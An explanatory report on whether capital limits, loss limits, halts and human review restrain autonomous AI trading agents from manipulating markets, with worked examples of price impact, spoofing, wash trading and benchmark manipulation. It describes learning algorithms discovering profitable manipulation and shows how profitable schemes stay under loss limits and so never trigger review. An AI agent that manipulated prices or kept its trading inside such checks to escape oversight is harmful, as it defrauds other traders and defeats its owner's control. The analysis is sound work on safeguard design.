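# Capital limits and loss limits as safeguards on autonomous trading agents

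## What are capital and loss limits, and what are they meant to stop?

A capital limit is a cap on the money, borrowing or position size that a trader may use. A loss limit is a preset loss that triggers a control, such as stopping the trading, selling the holdings or calling in a person. Brokers and trading firms used both limits on human traders and simple trading programs long before artificial intelligence became a concern, mostly to keep one bad day from ruining the firm. The limits may have a second use with trading agents, which are programs that choose and send orders without a person approving each one. An agent seeking profit might manipulate the market, either because it was told to or because it finds that manipulation is profitable, and limiting its capital might prevent this.

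*AI in Capital Markets* (2026), a report from the Dutch financial markets regulator, the AFM, illustrates the problem with a thought experiment set ten years ahead. In it, agents learn that certain sequences of actions move prices in profitable ways, even though nobody trains them to manipulate. The AFM calls the scenario an unrealistic extreme.

### Orders, prices and borrowed money

Most exchanges run on an order book, a list of the orders that are waiting to trade. A waiting order to buy is a bid and a waiting order to sell is an ask. Anyone who wants to trade at once must accept the prices on the other side of the book, best price first. Suppose the book for a thinly traded share looks like this:

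| Bids (waiting to buy) | Asks (waiting to sell) |
|---|---|
| 200 shares at $10.00 | 100 shares at $10.02 |
| 300 shares at $9.97 | 300 shares at $10.05 |
| 400 shares at $9.90 | 500 shares at $10.10 |

An agent that buys 400 shares at once uses up the two cheapest asks and pays $4,017. The cheapest ask left is $10.10, so the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask rises from $10.01 to $10.05. The agent's own order caused this change, which traders call price impact. If the agent then sells all 400 shares before anyone places new orders, it gets $10.00 a share for half of them and $9.97 a share for the rest, or $3,994 in total. A sequence of trades that returns the agent to its starting position is a round trip, and this one cost $23 before fees.

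The agent has a long position while it holds the shares, and gains if the price rises. To take a short position, a trader borrows shares, sells them and has to buy them back later, so the trader gains if the price falls. The difference matters for any limit on losses because a buyer who has borrowed nothing can lose only what the shares cost, while a short seller's potential loss is unlimited because there is no limit to how high the price can rise.

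Suppose the agent paid for its 400 shares with $2,017 of its owner's money, called the margin, and a $2,000 loan from the broker. The broker keeps revaluing the position at the market price, which is called marking to market. At $9.50 the shares are worth $3,800, which leaves the owner $1,800 after subtracting the loan. That is a loss of $217, although the agent has sold nothing. If the owner's part drops below some fraction of the position's value, say a quarter, the broker asks for more money and may sell the shares if none arrives. Here that happens when the share price falls below about $6.67.

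Most loss limits rely on marking to market, which an agent's own trades can distort. In the example, the agent's buying raised the latest trade price, which the broker uses to measure losses, to $10.05. Just after the purchase, the account therefore shows shares worth $4,020 and a profit of $3, but the agent could sell them at that moment for only $3,994.

### Market manipulation

Market manipulation is trading or placing orders to create a false price or a false impression of supply and demand. The term usually also covers spreading false information for the same purpose.

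Trade-based manipulation uses real purchases and sales. A trader buys to push the price up, others take the rise as a sign of good news and buy too, and the trader sells to them. Order-based manipulation uses orders that never trade. Its best-known form is spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders the trader intends to cancel. For example, the holder of those 400 shares could post a bid for 5,000 more at $9.97, wait for others to raise their bids, sell to them and cancel. Information-based manipulation uses false news. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a fake press release from 2000 that cost Emulex $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Benchmark manipulation targets a reference price used to settle other contracts, such as a day's closing price. The manipulator can lose money on the trades and still profit overall from an outside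 position, a holding in another market or account that gains when the manipulated price moves.

These methods need very different amounts of money. Buying up a share ties up capital with every purchase. The spoofed bid would cost almost $50,000 if it traded, but it isn't meant to trade, so a capital limit restricts it only if the limit counts unfilled orders as well as holdings. A false press release needs no trading capital except for the position meant to profit from it.

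### Three kinds of trading software

A rule-based algorithm follows instructions that a programmer wrote, such as splitting a large order into a hundred small ones. If it spoofs, somebody most likely programmed it to. From here on, "learning algorithm" means a reinforcement-learning trader, which tries actions and repeats those that earned more reward. The programmer chooses the reward but not the trades, so the algorithm could learn to manipulate the market even though nothing in the code tells it to.

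A language-model agent uses a large language model to read text and prices, call tools and make decisions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, contrasts such agents with earlier machine-learning models that produced a forecast without explicit reasoning. The newer systems often run a loop in which they take in market information, store experience, reason about a decision, trade, and adjust to the outcome. They can adjust by changing their stored notes without changing the model itself. A loss lowers a learning algorithm's reward, which by design changes what the algorithm does next, but a language-model agent may receive the loss only as another line of text, and its response depends on how the model interprets that text. These kinds of agent overlap, since some developers also train language models for trading by reinforcement learning.

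### Where this software trades in late 2026

Algorithms already do a large part of all trading. Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research*, citing exchange data, reports that they accounted for 50% of share trading on India's National Stock Exchange in the 2025 financial year, up from 17% in 2011. Such totals include both fixed-rule and learning algorithms, so the share of learning algorithms is much less clear. AFM lists harm from self-learning trading algorithms as a risk. It also wants supervisors to define accountability standards before firms deploy AI trading agents at scale, which suggests it did not think supervisors had done so by April 2026.

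Language-model agents reached ordinary investors in 2026. On 27 May, Robinhood (2026), an app-based US broker for retail investors, let customers connect their own agents to a separate account that holds only what the owner puts in. SiliconANGLE's *Robinhood opens its platform to AI agents for trading* (2026) described Robinhood as one of the first mainstream consumer finance brands to give outside agents authorized access to a brokerage. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July and were mostly experimenting. Some set agents against each other, and some seemed to want the agent more for research than for trading. The service began with shares and soon added options.

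Wang and Saxena report more than 150,000 agent accounts by September. That month Robinhood also launched agents inside its own app, so customers no longer had to bring one from elsewhere, according to Asianet Newsable's *HOOD Stock Drops 5% After-Hours*. In October its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, told investors that the agent accounts held more than $250 million, according to 金融界's Chinese version of the call, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). That is roughly $1,700 an account, or less if the number of accounts had grown since September. Crypto Valley Journal's *Robinhood misses profit estimates after crypto slump* reports 28.7 million customers with funded accounts, so perhaps one in 190 had an agent account. Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading* lists Webull, Public.com and eToro as brokers with related services, and Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, announced its own in June.

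Agents also trade where no broker has set up a special account for them. CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying* describes a system built by a hydrologist who had never traded. It runs around the clock without supervision on Polymarket and Kalshi, two markets for contracts on the outcomes of events. The system sizes its own positions and manages its own risk, using rules the hydrologist chose. The commentary also cites analysts' estimate that AI agents operate more than 30% of the wallets on Polymarket, though it is unclear what the analysts counted as an agent.

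Large institutions have moved more slowly. Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, and that this could change quickly. Two investment firms fit her description. Republic World reports that Man Group has agents that propose and test trading ideas, and that Balyasny says about 95% of its investment teams use its AI research platform. Seers (2026) reported a survey in which 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI, but it covered finance of every kind, so it is limited evidence about trading. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, quoted by CNA, concluded in April that the financial system had not yet adopted agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk, though the risks were likely to grow. In November professional traders still called agentic traders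 a long way off, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of human relationships, according to St. Clair (2026) in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*. The traders also have jobs to protect, but the Bank does not have that interest and describes current use in much the same way.

### The controls

People use "limit", "stop" and "kill switch" loosely, but they are different controls. The table shows how each control applies to the agent that bought 400 shares for $4,017.

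| Control | What it does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Capital limit | Caps money, borrowing or position size | The agent may hold no more than 400 shares |
| Loss limit | Sets off another control at a preset loss | A daily limit of $200 acts when the price reaches about $9.54 |
| Stop-loss | Closes a position once the price reaches a set level | At $9.50 an order goes out to sell all 400 shares |
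| Halt, or kill switch | Stops the agent from sending orders and leaves its positions as they are | The agent still has the 400 shares and cannot sell them |
| Human review | Has a person examine the agent's trades and decide whether it may go on | The owner reads the day's orders before switching the agent back on |

A loss limit that "stops the agent" could mean either a stop-loss or a halt, which do nearly opposite things. A stop-loss sends one more order, selling the position at whatever bids are available in a market that is already falling. A halt prevents the agent from sending any orders, so the owner still holds the position and loses more if the price keeps falling.

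Some loss limits measure losses from the account's starting balance, while others measure drawdown, which is the fall from the account's highest value. An account that climbs from $2,000 to $2,600 and then drops to $2,100 is $100 above its starting balance but has a drawdown of $500. A $500 limit would trigger if it measured drawdown, but not if it measured losses from the starting balance.

Ordinary code or the broker can enforce any of these controls outside the model, where the agent's own reasoning cannot change or skip them. By contrast, the agent could ignore an instruction to risk no more than $200. Breeden uses "kill switches" to mean a mechanism that would limit or stop trading across a whole market, but in what follows, a halt applies to one agent.

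### The argument for financial limits

The case for money as a safeguard against manipulation comes down to four claims.

1. Manipulation costs money. Pushing a price up means buying dear and selling cheap, as in the $23 round trip, so an agent that tries it will usually end up poorer.
2. Limited capital bounds the harm. An agent with $1,700 could buy about 169 of the shares in the book above, which would raise the midpoint by one and a half cents. In a heavily traded share nobody would notice.
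3. Losses change the strategy. An agent that loses by manipulating gives it up, either because it learns from the loss or because a halt takes away the opportunity.
4. Losses bring in a person. Once a loss limit has acted, someone looks at what the agent did, recognises the manipulation and corrects the agent or shuts it down. Since a person can hardly approve every action of every agent, an alarm that rings only when money goes missing is attractive.

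The claims about strategy and review both depend on the claim about cost. Profitable manipulation produces no loss for the agent to learn from or to trigger a review. For a learning algorithm, profit is the reward, so the mechanism meant to discourage manipulation reinforces it. The claim about capital is stronger, since a cap constrains an agent whether it is making or losing money. But the cap must be fixed, because a limit equal to the account balance rises with every profit the agent makes.

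Ordinary tests of trading agents are a poor guide to any of this. Xia and colleagues found 80 systems that had been evaluated on their trades, but only 47 of those evaluations reported explicit transaction costs. Many such tests are backtests, which replay past prices. Those prices do not react to the agent's orders, so a backtest cannot show what manipulation would cost or earn.

### Protecting the owner and protecting the market

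Financial limits can serve two aims, protecting the account's owner and protecting other people, and success at one is easily mistaken for success at the other. The owner's protection follows almost directly from arithmetic, since an agent that holds $1,700, borrows nothing and sells nothing short cannot lose more than $1,700. But a limit on the agent's balance does not measure other people's losses, such as those of someone who bought at a false price or whose contract settled on a false closing price.

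Many small accounts can also disrupt a market together. In a simulated market that Wang and Saxena built from the measured decisions of language models, one fake headline caused a crash in every run with 400 agents, because each agent sold its whole position at about the same time. Hard loss limits outside the model prevented the crash, so limits on single accounts can sometimes protect a market too. In that experiment, though, the loss limits could take effect because the agents had been deceived and were losing money.

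An agent that manipulates the market at a profit can stay within every loss limit. Its owner may still have to answer to the regulator, because AFM holds that market participants remain fully accountable for what their systems do, however complex the technology.

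## Why does moving a price usually lose money, and when does it pay?

The argument for financial limits assumes that manipulation costs the manipulator money. This holds for an agent whose trades draw no reaction from other traders, like the one that lost $23 on 400 shares, but it can fail when others react or when buying moves the price more than selling does. Understanding when it fails requires knowing why trades move prices.

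### Why trades move prices

A large buy order uses up the cheapest asks and raises the price. Part of that rise often remains after new orders refill the book, and economists usually explain this by information. *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox and colleagues, 2018) describes a firm that makes a business of posting bids and asks without knowing who is trading with it. A buyer may have good news about the company, and nobody buys because of bad news, so the firm treats each purchase as evidence that the share is worth a little more and raises its quotes. It lowers them after a sale for the same reason.

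Albert Kyle turned this into a formula in 1985. In his model an insider knows what a share will finally be worth, while other people trade for reasons that have nothing to do with its value. Market makers, who set the price, see only the sum of all orders and set the price at their best estimate of the value given that sum. Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, summarise the result. The model has a single linear equilibrium, in which

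new price = old price + λ × (shares bought − shares sold).

λ (lambda) is the price impact of one share. When λ is low, the market is liquid, so large orders barely move the price. Since market makers can't tell whose order is whose, an uninformed agent's order moves the price as far as an insider's order of the same size. The economist Fischer Black suspected that an uninformed trader could profit by posing as an informed one. Huberman and Stanzl proved that this doesn't work in Kyle's model.

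### A round trip that loses $400

Suppose λ is $0.0001, so that buying 10,000 shares raises the price by $1. An agent buys 10,000 shares in many tiny orders, which pushes the price from $10 to $11, and pays $10.50 a share on average. It then sells the shares in the same way, which pushes the price back to $10, and receives $10.50 a share on average. The agent gains nothing from moving the price and loses what it spent on trading, namely fees and the gap between bid and ask. At $0.02 a share each way, that loss is $400.

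The impact cancels only because the orders are tiny. In Kyle's model, a whole order trades at the price it produces. If an agent bought everything in one order and sold it all in another, it would pay $11 a share and receive $10, losing another $10,000. With a hundred equal orders each way, the extra loss is $100. So $400 is about the least an agent can lose on this round trip if nobody else trades.

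### What other buyers change

Now let other traders buy F shares after the agent has bought, and hold them while the agent sells. Their buying lifts the price by $0.0001 × F, and the agent sells everything at prices that much higher. Its profit is

10,000 × ($0.0001 × F − $0.04),

which is positive once F exceeds 400 shares. The agent needs others to buy only 4% as much as it bought itself.

| Shares bought by others (F) | Agent trades 10,000 shares | Agent trades 1,000 shares |
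|---|---|---|
| 0 | loses $400 | loses $40 |
| 400 | breaks even | breaks even |
| 1,000 | gains $600 | gains $60 |
| 5,000 | gains $4,600 | gains $460 |

The profit per share is $0.0001 × F − $0.04, which doesn't depend on the size of the agent's position. A capital limit that cuts the position to a tenth therefore cuts the profit to a tenth, but never turns it into a loss.

This assumes that F stays the same however much the agent buys. That would be roughly right if the other buyers were reacting to a false rumour or a spoofed bid, but if they were reacting to the rise in price, a smaller purchase would attract fewer of them. Suppose they buy one share for every ten that the agent buys. The agent then gains $600 with 10,000 shares, breaks even with 4,000 and loses $30 with 1,000, so a limit below 4,000 shares would make this manipulation lose money.

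The other traders can lose more than the agent gains. If they buy 5,000 shares (F = 5,000), they pay $11.25 a share on average. If the shares turn out to be worth the original $10, they lose $6,250, while the agent has made $4,600.

### Why would anyone follow?

Allen and Gale (1992), in *Stock-Price Manipulation*, showed that a speculator who has no inside information and spreads no rumours can profit simply by buying and selling shares. This is possible even when everyone in the market is rational, provided that investors see some chance that the speculator is informed. Investors can't tell whether a large buyer knows of a coming takeover or is a manipulator, and they pay more because the takeover might be real.

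Huberman and Stanzl point out that Allen and Gale's model restricts how much each trader can trade, and that this restriction is why the manipulation doesn't destroy the equilibrium. This matters for capital limits because manipulation is profitable in the model even though trade size is limited.

Jarrow (1992), in *Market Manipulation, Bubbles, Corners, and Short Squeezes*, set a stricter test by looking for strategies that let a large trader, meaning anyone whose trades change prices, make money without risk. He found that such strategies exist under reasonable assumptions about how prices behave, and he gave conditions that rule them out. Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, explain that one thing that makes these strategies possible is price momentum, where a rise the trader causes today tends to raise later prices too. The F shares in the example are momentum of this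 kind. Jarrow (1994), in *Derivative Security Markets, Market Manipulation, and Option Pricing Theory*, showed that introducing a derivative, such as an option on the share, can create opportunities that would not otherwise exist.

A manipulator can profit even without followers if purchases move the price more than sales do. *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information* (Allen and Gorton, 1991) gives a reason why they might. People who need cash often have to sell at once, but people with cash to invest can usually wait until they are less likely to be trading against someone informed. At other times, a purchase is therefore more likely than a sale to come from an informed trader, so market makers change the price more in response to it. If each share sold moved the price only 90% as far as each share bought, the agent would gain $100 on the round trip of 10,000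 shares. It would lose $35 with 1,000 shares, because the gain from the asymmetry grows with the square of the position, while trading costs grow in proportion to it.

Other models rely on investors who make mistakes or are forced to trade. Mei, Wu and Zhou, in *Behavior Based Manipulation*, assume that some investors are less willing to sell shares at a loss than at a gain. A manipulator can profit from this by accumulating shares while pushing the price up and then selling. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2004), in *Predatory Trading*, study traders who know that someone else needs to sell. These traders sell too, the price falls too far, and they buy back at the lower price. This reverses the example, with forced sellers in place of eager buyers. A loss limit on someone else's account could force such sales.

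### When the pricing rule leaves an opening

Huberman and Stanzl imagine a trader who has no opinion about a share but has studied how its price responds to trades. They call a round trip with a positive expected profit a price manipulation, and ask which rules of price impact make such manipulation impossible.

In their answer, temporary impact affects only the price of the trade itself, while permanent impact carries over into later prices. If the rule for permanent impact is the same at all times, it has to be linear, so ten times as many shares must move the price ten times as far. Temporary impact can follow a more complicated rule.

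Suppose instead that permanent impact grows with the square root of order size, so that an order for 100 shares moves the price by 1 cent and one for 10,000 shares moves it by only 10 cents. The agent buys 10,000 shares in a hundred orders of 100, which raises the price from $10 to $11, and pays about $10.50 a share. It then sells everything in one order, which lowers the price by 10 cents, and receives $10.90 a share. After $400 of trading costs it has made about $3,550, without deceiving anyone or having other traders follow it. If impact grew faster than order size, the agent would buy in large orders and sell in small ones. Huberman and Stanzl prove that a similar strategy exists whenever permanent impact is not a linear function of order size. Repeating the trades makes the profit grow roughly with the square of their number, so it eventually exceeds the trading costs.

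Even when impact is linear, a trader can profit from moving the price if the market becomes liquid quickly enough. In another of their examples, the price starts at $10, each share moves it by $1 in the first two periods, and trades don't move it at all in the third. A trader who buys one share in each of the first two periods pays $11 and $12, then sells both at $12 and gains $1. Buying q shares each time gains q² dollars, so a smaller position again earns less but doesn't lose money, at least before trading costs. The strategy fails if the market becomes less liquid instead, because the trader has to close the position at worse prices.

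Real price impact also fades. Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, examined which combinations of fading speed and impact shape exclude profitable round trips. If impact fades exponentially, losing the same fraction every minute, only linear impact excludes them. Intuitively, hardly any impact fades over a few seconds, so it behaves like permanent impact and the square-root trick works. For other patterns of fading, Gatheral derived inequalities that link shape and speed. But Schneider and Lillo (2016), in *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage*, point to later work that found inconsistencies even in models that meet Gatheral's conditions.

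These theorems matter more because measured impact is usually not linear. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, cite studies in which the immediate impact of single trades is concave, meaning that it grows more slowly than order size, as the square root does. Either traders in real markets can profit simply by splitting purchases and bundling sales, or the simple rules misdescribe those markets. Huberman and Stanzl found that three empirical models of price impact all implied that manipulation was feasible, and they advised changing the models.

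For heavily traded shares that is the more plausible reading, since professional traders would compete away a profit that required only a formula. Also, only permanent impact has to be linear, and immediate impact can be different. Guéant, in *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013), set out to build a rule with concave overall impact and no profitable round trip. *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) contains another. In this second rule, the price responds linearly to the balance of buying and selling, and impact is concave because other traders' orders push back as the price moves away. The paper proves that no round trip has a negative expected cost under this rule, but the proof measures costs in the logarithm of the price and doesn't cover costs in dollars.

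If some market did have non-linear permanent impact, it isn't obvious that a capital limit would help. Tsaknaki and colleagues work out a simple case in which a trader buys α shares in each of several periods and then sells them all in the remaining ones. The expected profit has the form

A × α^(1+δ) − B × α²,

where δ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller the more strongly impact curves. B reflects temporary trading costs. A is positive if, for example, the trader buys slowly and sells quickly. For small α the first term is larger, so small round trips pay, and very large ones lose. In this model a cap on capital would remove the losing trades and leave profitable ones.

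The model has no fixed cost per share. Adding one, such as $0.02, makes very small round trips lose money as well, because the cost grows in proportion to α, which outweighs the α^(1+δ) term when trades are very small. Manipulation then pays only in a middle range of trade sizes, or not at all if costs are high enough. A capital limit can work in this case, but only if it keeps the agent below that range.

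*Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (Zhou, Chen and Wei, 2026) reports a related result from a simulated market in which one large trader repeatedly accumulates shares, pushes the price up and sells. Replacing square-root impact with linear impact removes the transition to self-sustaining cycles. This result does not fully support the title. Zhou and colleagues note that the transition marks where lasting cycles begin, not where profit begins. Their large trader made money at all four levels of capital they tried, and made the most at the second smallest. They also contradict themselves, describing the market of small traders under linear impact as stable in the abstract and unstable in the body of the paper.

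### Do losses discipline manipulators?

Milton Friedman's 1953 essay on exchange rates gives the classic argument for why moving a price usually loses money. Speculators who drive prices away from their proper level must on average buy high and sell low, so they lose money until they give up or run out. In 1991 the legal scholars Daniel Fischel and David Ross applied similar reasoning to manipulation through real trades, which they thought the likely losses would largely deter.

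Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea went further in a 2009 article on prediction markets, of which Polymarket is one. They added a manipulator to a model like Kyle's. The manipulator wants the price to be near some target and is willing to pay for that, and the other traders don't know the target. Anyone who knows the true odds can profit by trading against the manipulator, so traders spend more on finding out the odds, and the price can become more accurate on average than it would have been without the manipulator. This is a better argument than Friedman's because it doesn't need the manipulator to give up; traders seeking a profit correct the price while the manipulation is still going on.

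In a model by Peck, an economist at Ohio State University, manipulation also fails. Some informed traders start out owning the asset and others start out short, and each side tries to mislead consumers in its own favour. Prices in the first period reveal the truth anyway. The owners still buy in that period, at a loss, presumably because doing nothing would look like bad news and cost them more. So a manipulator may keep trading even when the trades lose money. Without limits on short selling, the model has no equilibrium in which prices reveal the truth.

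Friedman acknowledged that his argument had a gap, because professional speculators might make money while a changing crowd of amateurs lost more. This happens in the example when others buy 5,000 shares. The manipulator does well, but the speculators as a group lose. Losses in that market discipline only the followers, and new ones can replace them.

Hanson and Oprea's argument depends on traders who can find out what the asset is worth. Aggarwal and Wu got nearly the opposite result from a model with a different kind of trader. In their model, an insider who knows that a share is worth little buys it anyway or spreads a rumour. The other traders, called information seekers, know nothing about the company. They watch prices, trading volume and rumours for signs that someone informed is buying, and compete for the shares when they think they see such signs. Adding more information seekers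 raises the manipulator's profit and makes manipulation more likely.

The disagreement is therefore about who trades against the manipulator. A manipulator loses money to traders who check the facts but profits from traders who infer the facts from the price. Trading agents that look for patterns in prices do the latter, so more of them could give manipulators more traders to profit from.

Checking the facts also takes time. Fox and colleagues describe traders who look for news whenever a price moves and trade against the move once they are confident there is none. Until then, the price stays wrong, and the manipulator has to sell before they finish checking. The amount it can sell is also limited, because in Aggarwal and Wu's model, trying to sell too many shares drives the information seekers away.

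### Did prosecuted manipulations pay?

Aggarwal and Wu examined 142 cases in which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, took action between January 1990 and October 2001. Prices rose throughout the manipulation and fell afterwards. They were higher when the manipulators sold than when they bought, whereas they would have been lower if buying and selling simply cancelled out. This suggests that many of the schemes made money, but the records didn't report profits consistently enough for Aggarwal and Wu to test this.

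The reported profits from single cases are large, but the manipulators used very different amounts of money to make them. In the WAMEX case, a share rose from $1.375 to $22 during a campaign of false statements and staged trades, and the regulator alleged profits of more than $24 million. Jonathan Lebed, a teenager in New Jersey, made $800,000 by posting messages about shares on internet boards and succeeded 11 times. At the other extreme, the manipulators of China Venture Capital used about 5.4 billion yuan to push its shares from 10 yuan to 84. The principal manipulator made between 110 and 169 million yuan, or 2–3% of the money used.

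Few of these schemes relied on trading alone. Many also involved rumours or wash sales, in which the same person is behind both sides of a trade. Corporate insiders took part in 48% of the 142 cases and brokers in 64%, so most manipulators could plausibly pass for informed traders. Nearly half of the cases were in over-the-counter markets, where companies had to disclose little, and only 2% were on the New York Stock Exchange. The evidence that manipulation pays therefore comes mostly from well-connected people trading small, illiquid shares.

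Aggarwal and Wu also mention Citigroup's trades of August 2004, which come closer to a pure round trip. The bank placed orders to sell €11 billion of European government bonds within two minutes, later bought back €4 billion, and made €15 million. The trading platform's rules required dealers to keep quoting prices within a narrow range, so prices couldn't fall as fast as Citigroup sold. Huberman and Stanzl's theory predicts this kind of opportunity, although here a rule created it and not the usual behaviour of traders.

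Prosecuted cases are a biased sample, and they could make manipulation look either more or less successful than it is. Manipulators who were caught may be less skilled than those who weren't, as Aggarwal and Wu acknowledge. But an attempt that fails to move the price is less likely to attract a regulator's attention, so the sample probably contains too few failures.

Asim Khwaja and Atif Mian avoided this problem by studying the daily trades of every broker on Pakistan's main stock exchange over 32 months, whether or not anyone had accused them. Their 2005 paper found that brokers trading for themselves earned annual returns 50 to 90 percentage points higher than outside investors did. It traced the difference to brokers who traded among themselves to raise a price, then sold to investors who buy whatever has gone up. This is the best evidence here that manipulation through trading can be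 profitable repeatedly. The brokers had partners to trade with and probably paid less per trade than their customers, so a customer's agent trying this alone would need more of those investors to follow it in order to break even.

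## How much capital does manipulation need?

A capital limit prevents manipulation only if it is lower than the amount the manipulation needs. That amount can be billions of dollars or almost nothing, depending on the method and on how heavily the asset trades.

| Method | Money it ties up | What it can lose | Limit that would restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying to push a price up | The full price of the shares until the agent sells them | Trading costs, and more if the price falls back first | A position cap that is small compared with the market's daily trading |
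| Wash trading | Very little, because the same money goes back and forth | Fees | A cap on total trading |
| Spoofing | Nothing, or whatever the broker reserves for unfilled orders | The loss on a fake order that somebody accepts | A cap that counts unfilled orders |
| Moving a settlement price | The shares, plus a deposit on the outside position | The loss on the shares, which the outside position repays | A cap on the outside position |
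| Spreading false news | Only the position meant to profit from it | The loss on that position | A cap on that position |

### Pushing a price in deep and thin markets

Traders often estimate an order's price impact with a square-root rule, which multiplies the price's typical daily move by the square root of the order's fraction of the day's trading. By this rule, an order that makes up a quarter of the day's trading moves the price by half a typical daily move. The rule is rough, but it shows how much the impact can differ between two hypothetical stocks.

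| | Heavily traded share | Thinly traded share |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded per day | $10 billion | $20,000 |
| Typical daily move | 2% | 5% |
| Order that moves the price 1% | $2.5 billion | $800 |
| Effect of a $1,700 order | Less than 0.001% | About 1.5% |

An agent with $1,700, roughly the average balance in Robinhood's agent accounts, can easily move the second price but not the first. A cap set as a fraction of daily trading would limit price impact more evenly across the two markets. At 1%, it would allow orders of $100 million in the first share and $200 in the second, and either order would move its price by a tenth of a typical daily move.

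Thin trading also limits what the agent can gain, because it has to sell in the same market. Even if followers lifted the price by 10%, an agent with $1,700 would make at most $170. Other people also couldn't lose very much in a day on a share with only $20,000 in daily trading. The claim that limited capital bounds the harm is therefore fairly sound for plain buying and selling.

Wash trading somewhat weakens a capital limit as a safeguard. Two accounts under one owner, one with $1,000 in cash and the other with $1,000 in shares, can trade the same shares back and forth a hundred times. That adds $100,000 to the reported trading, which is five days' worth for a share that normally trades $20,000 a day, and may convince others that there is real interest in the share. Neither account holds more than about $1,000 of shares at any time, and the owner loses only the fees.

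### Orders that aren't meant to trade

Suppose an agent wants to sell 1,000 shares. It posts a fake bid for 5,000 shares just below the best bid, and other traders raise their bids by 5 cents. The agent sells its shares to them and cancels the fake bid, gaining $50. But someone may sell to the fake bid before the agent cancels it. If getting rid of the 5,000 unwanted shares costs 25 cents each, the agent loses $1,250, so it breaks even if one in 26 of its fake bids is filled.

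If only one attempt in a hundred fails, the 99 successes bring in $4,950, at $50 each, and the failure loses $1,250. A loss limit might stop the agent after the failure, but on average 99 successes come first. Even then, a daily limit of $1,000 may not stop it, because the limit counts the loss together with that day's gains. Six earlier successes that day would reduce the net loss to $950.

A spoofer can lower the risk of having its bids filled by placing them further below the best price, because higher bids trade first. Eun Jung Lee, Kyong Shik Eom and Kyung Suh Park found such orders in a 2013 study of the Korea Exchange. They counted an order as spoofing only if it was at least six price steps away from the market, unusually large, and followed by an order on the other side and a cancellation. Orders that far away could still mislead people because the exchange published the total size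 of all orders on each side of the book.

In *Spoofing in Equilibrium* (2020), Basil Williams and Andrzej Skrzypacz presented a model in which spoofing can remain profitable even though everyone knows it happens. Some orders in the model come from people with real information, and honest traders sometimes cancel orders too. Anyone who ignored every order that could be fake would miss the information in the honest ones, so prices keep responding to orders. Spoofing harms other traders because it makes prices slower to reflect information and widens the gap between bid and ask.

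Williams and Skrzypacz's argument doesn't require the spoofer to be rich or the market to be thin. If nobody had information, nobody would respond to orders. They found that spoofing is most common when informed traders are neither very rare nor very numerous, which they take to mean markets of intermediate liquidity. Prosecutors have also found spoofing in very liquid markets. In 2020, JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing in futures on precious metals and US Treasury bonds.

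*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models spoofing by a learning algorithm. The algorithm trades towards a target level of growth. Poor liquidity sometimes blocks the trade that would reach the target, and spoofing can remove that obstacle. In an illustrative simulation on US share index prices from early 1995, the manipulative strategy earned more than honest trading or simply holding. This is weak evidence about real profits, because the model charges fees only for orders that trade and the spoofer can always cancel in time. It does show what the algorithm's reward would be if nobody ever accepted its fake orders.

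Even a capital limit that counts unfilled orders doesn't always prevent spoofing. It would stop an agent with $1,700 from posting a bid for 5,000 shares, but in a thin market the agent may not need such a large bid. If the best bid is for 200 shares at $10, the agent can use its $1,700 to bid for another 170 at that price, and it can reuse the money as soon as it cancels the order.

### Losing on shares to gain on a contract

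In benchmark manipulation, the outside position can be a cash-settled contract. A cash-settled contract on a share pays the difference between the share's settlement price and an agreed price, without any shares changing hands.

An agent trades the $10 share whose price rises by $0.0001 with each share bought. It first acquires a contract on 15,000 shares that pays, for each share, any amount by which the settlement price exceeds $10. Just before settlement, it buys 10,000 shares in many small orders at an average of $10.50, which raises the price to $11. The contract pays $15,000. No good news arrives, so the price falls back to $10 before the agent sells. Its selling then pushes the price down to $9, and the agent receives an average of $9.50 a share. Including $400 of trading costs, the stock account loses $10,400.

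| Moment | Share price | Stock account | Contract | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has bought and the contract settles | $11 | +$4,800 | +$15,000 | +$19,800 |
| The price has fallen back | $10 | −$5,200 | +$15,000 | +$9,800 |
| The agent has sold | $9 | −$10,400 | +$15,000 | +$4,600 |

At settlement, when the people on the other side of the contract lose their $15,000, the stock account shows a profit. A $5,000 loss limit on that account triggers only after the price has fallen back. If the limit triggers a stop-loss, it sells shares the agent was about to sell anyway. A loss limit on the two accounts together never triggers, because their combined position is in profit at every stage. A drawdown limit on both might trigger, since the combined profit falls from $19,800 to $4,600, but that fall also comes after settlement.

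A cap on the shares doesn't prevent this either. If the agent buys q shares and the contract covers N shares, its profit is

q × ($0.0001 × (N − q) − $0.04),

which is positive whenever the contract covers over 400 shares more than the agent buys. With a contract on 15,000 shares, the results are:

| Shares bought | Rise in settlement price | Loss on shares | Gain on contract | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
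| 100 | $0.01 | $5 | $150 | $145 |
| 1,000 | $0.10 | $140 | $1,500 | $1,360 |
| 7,300 | $0.73 | $5,621 | $10,950 | $5,329 |
| 10,000 | $1.00 | $10,400 | $15,000 | $4,600 |

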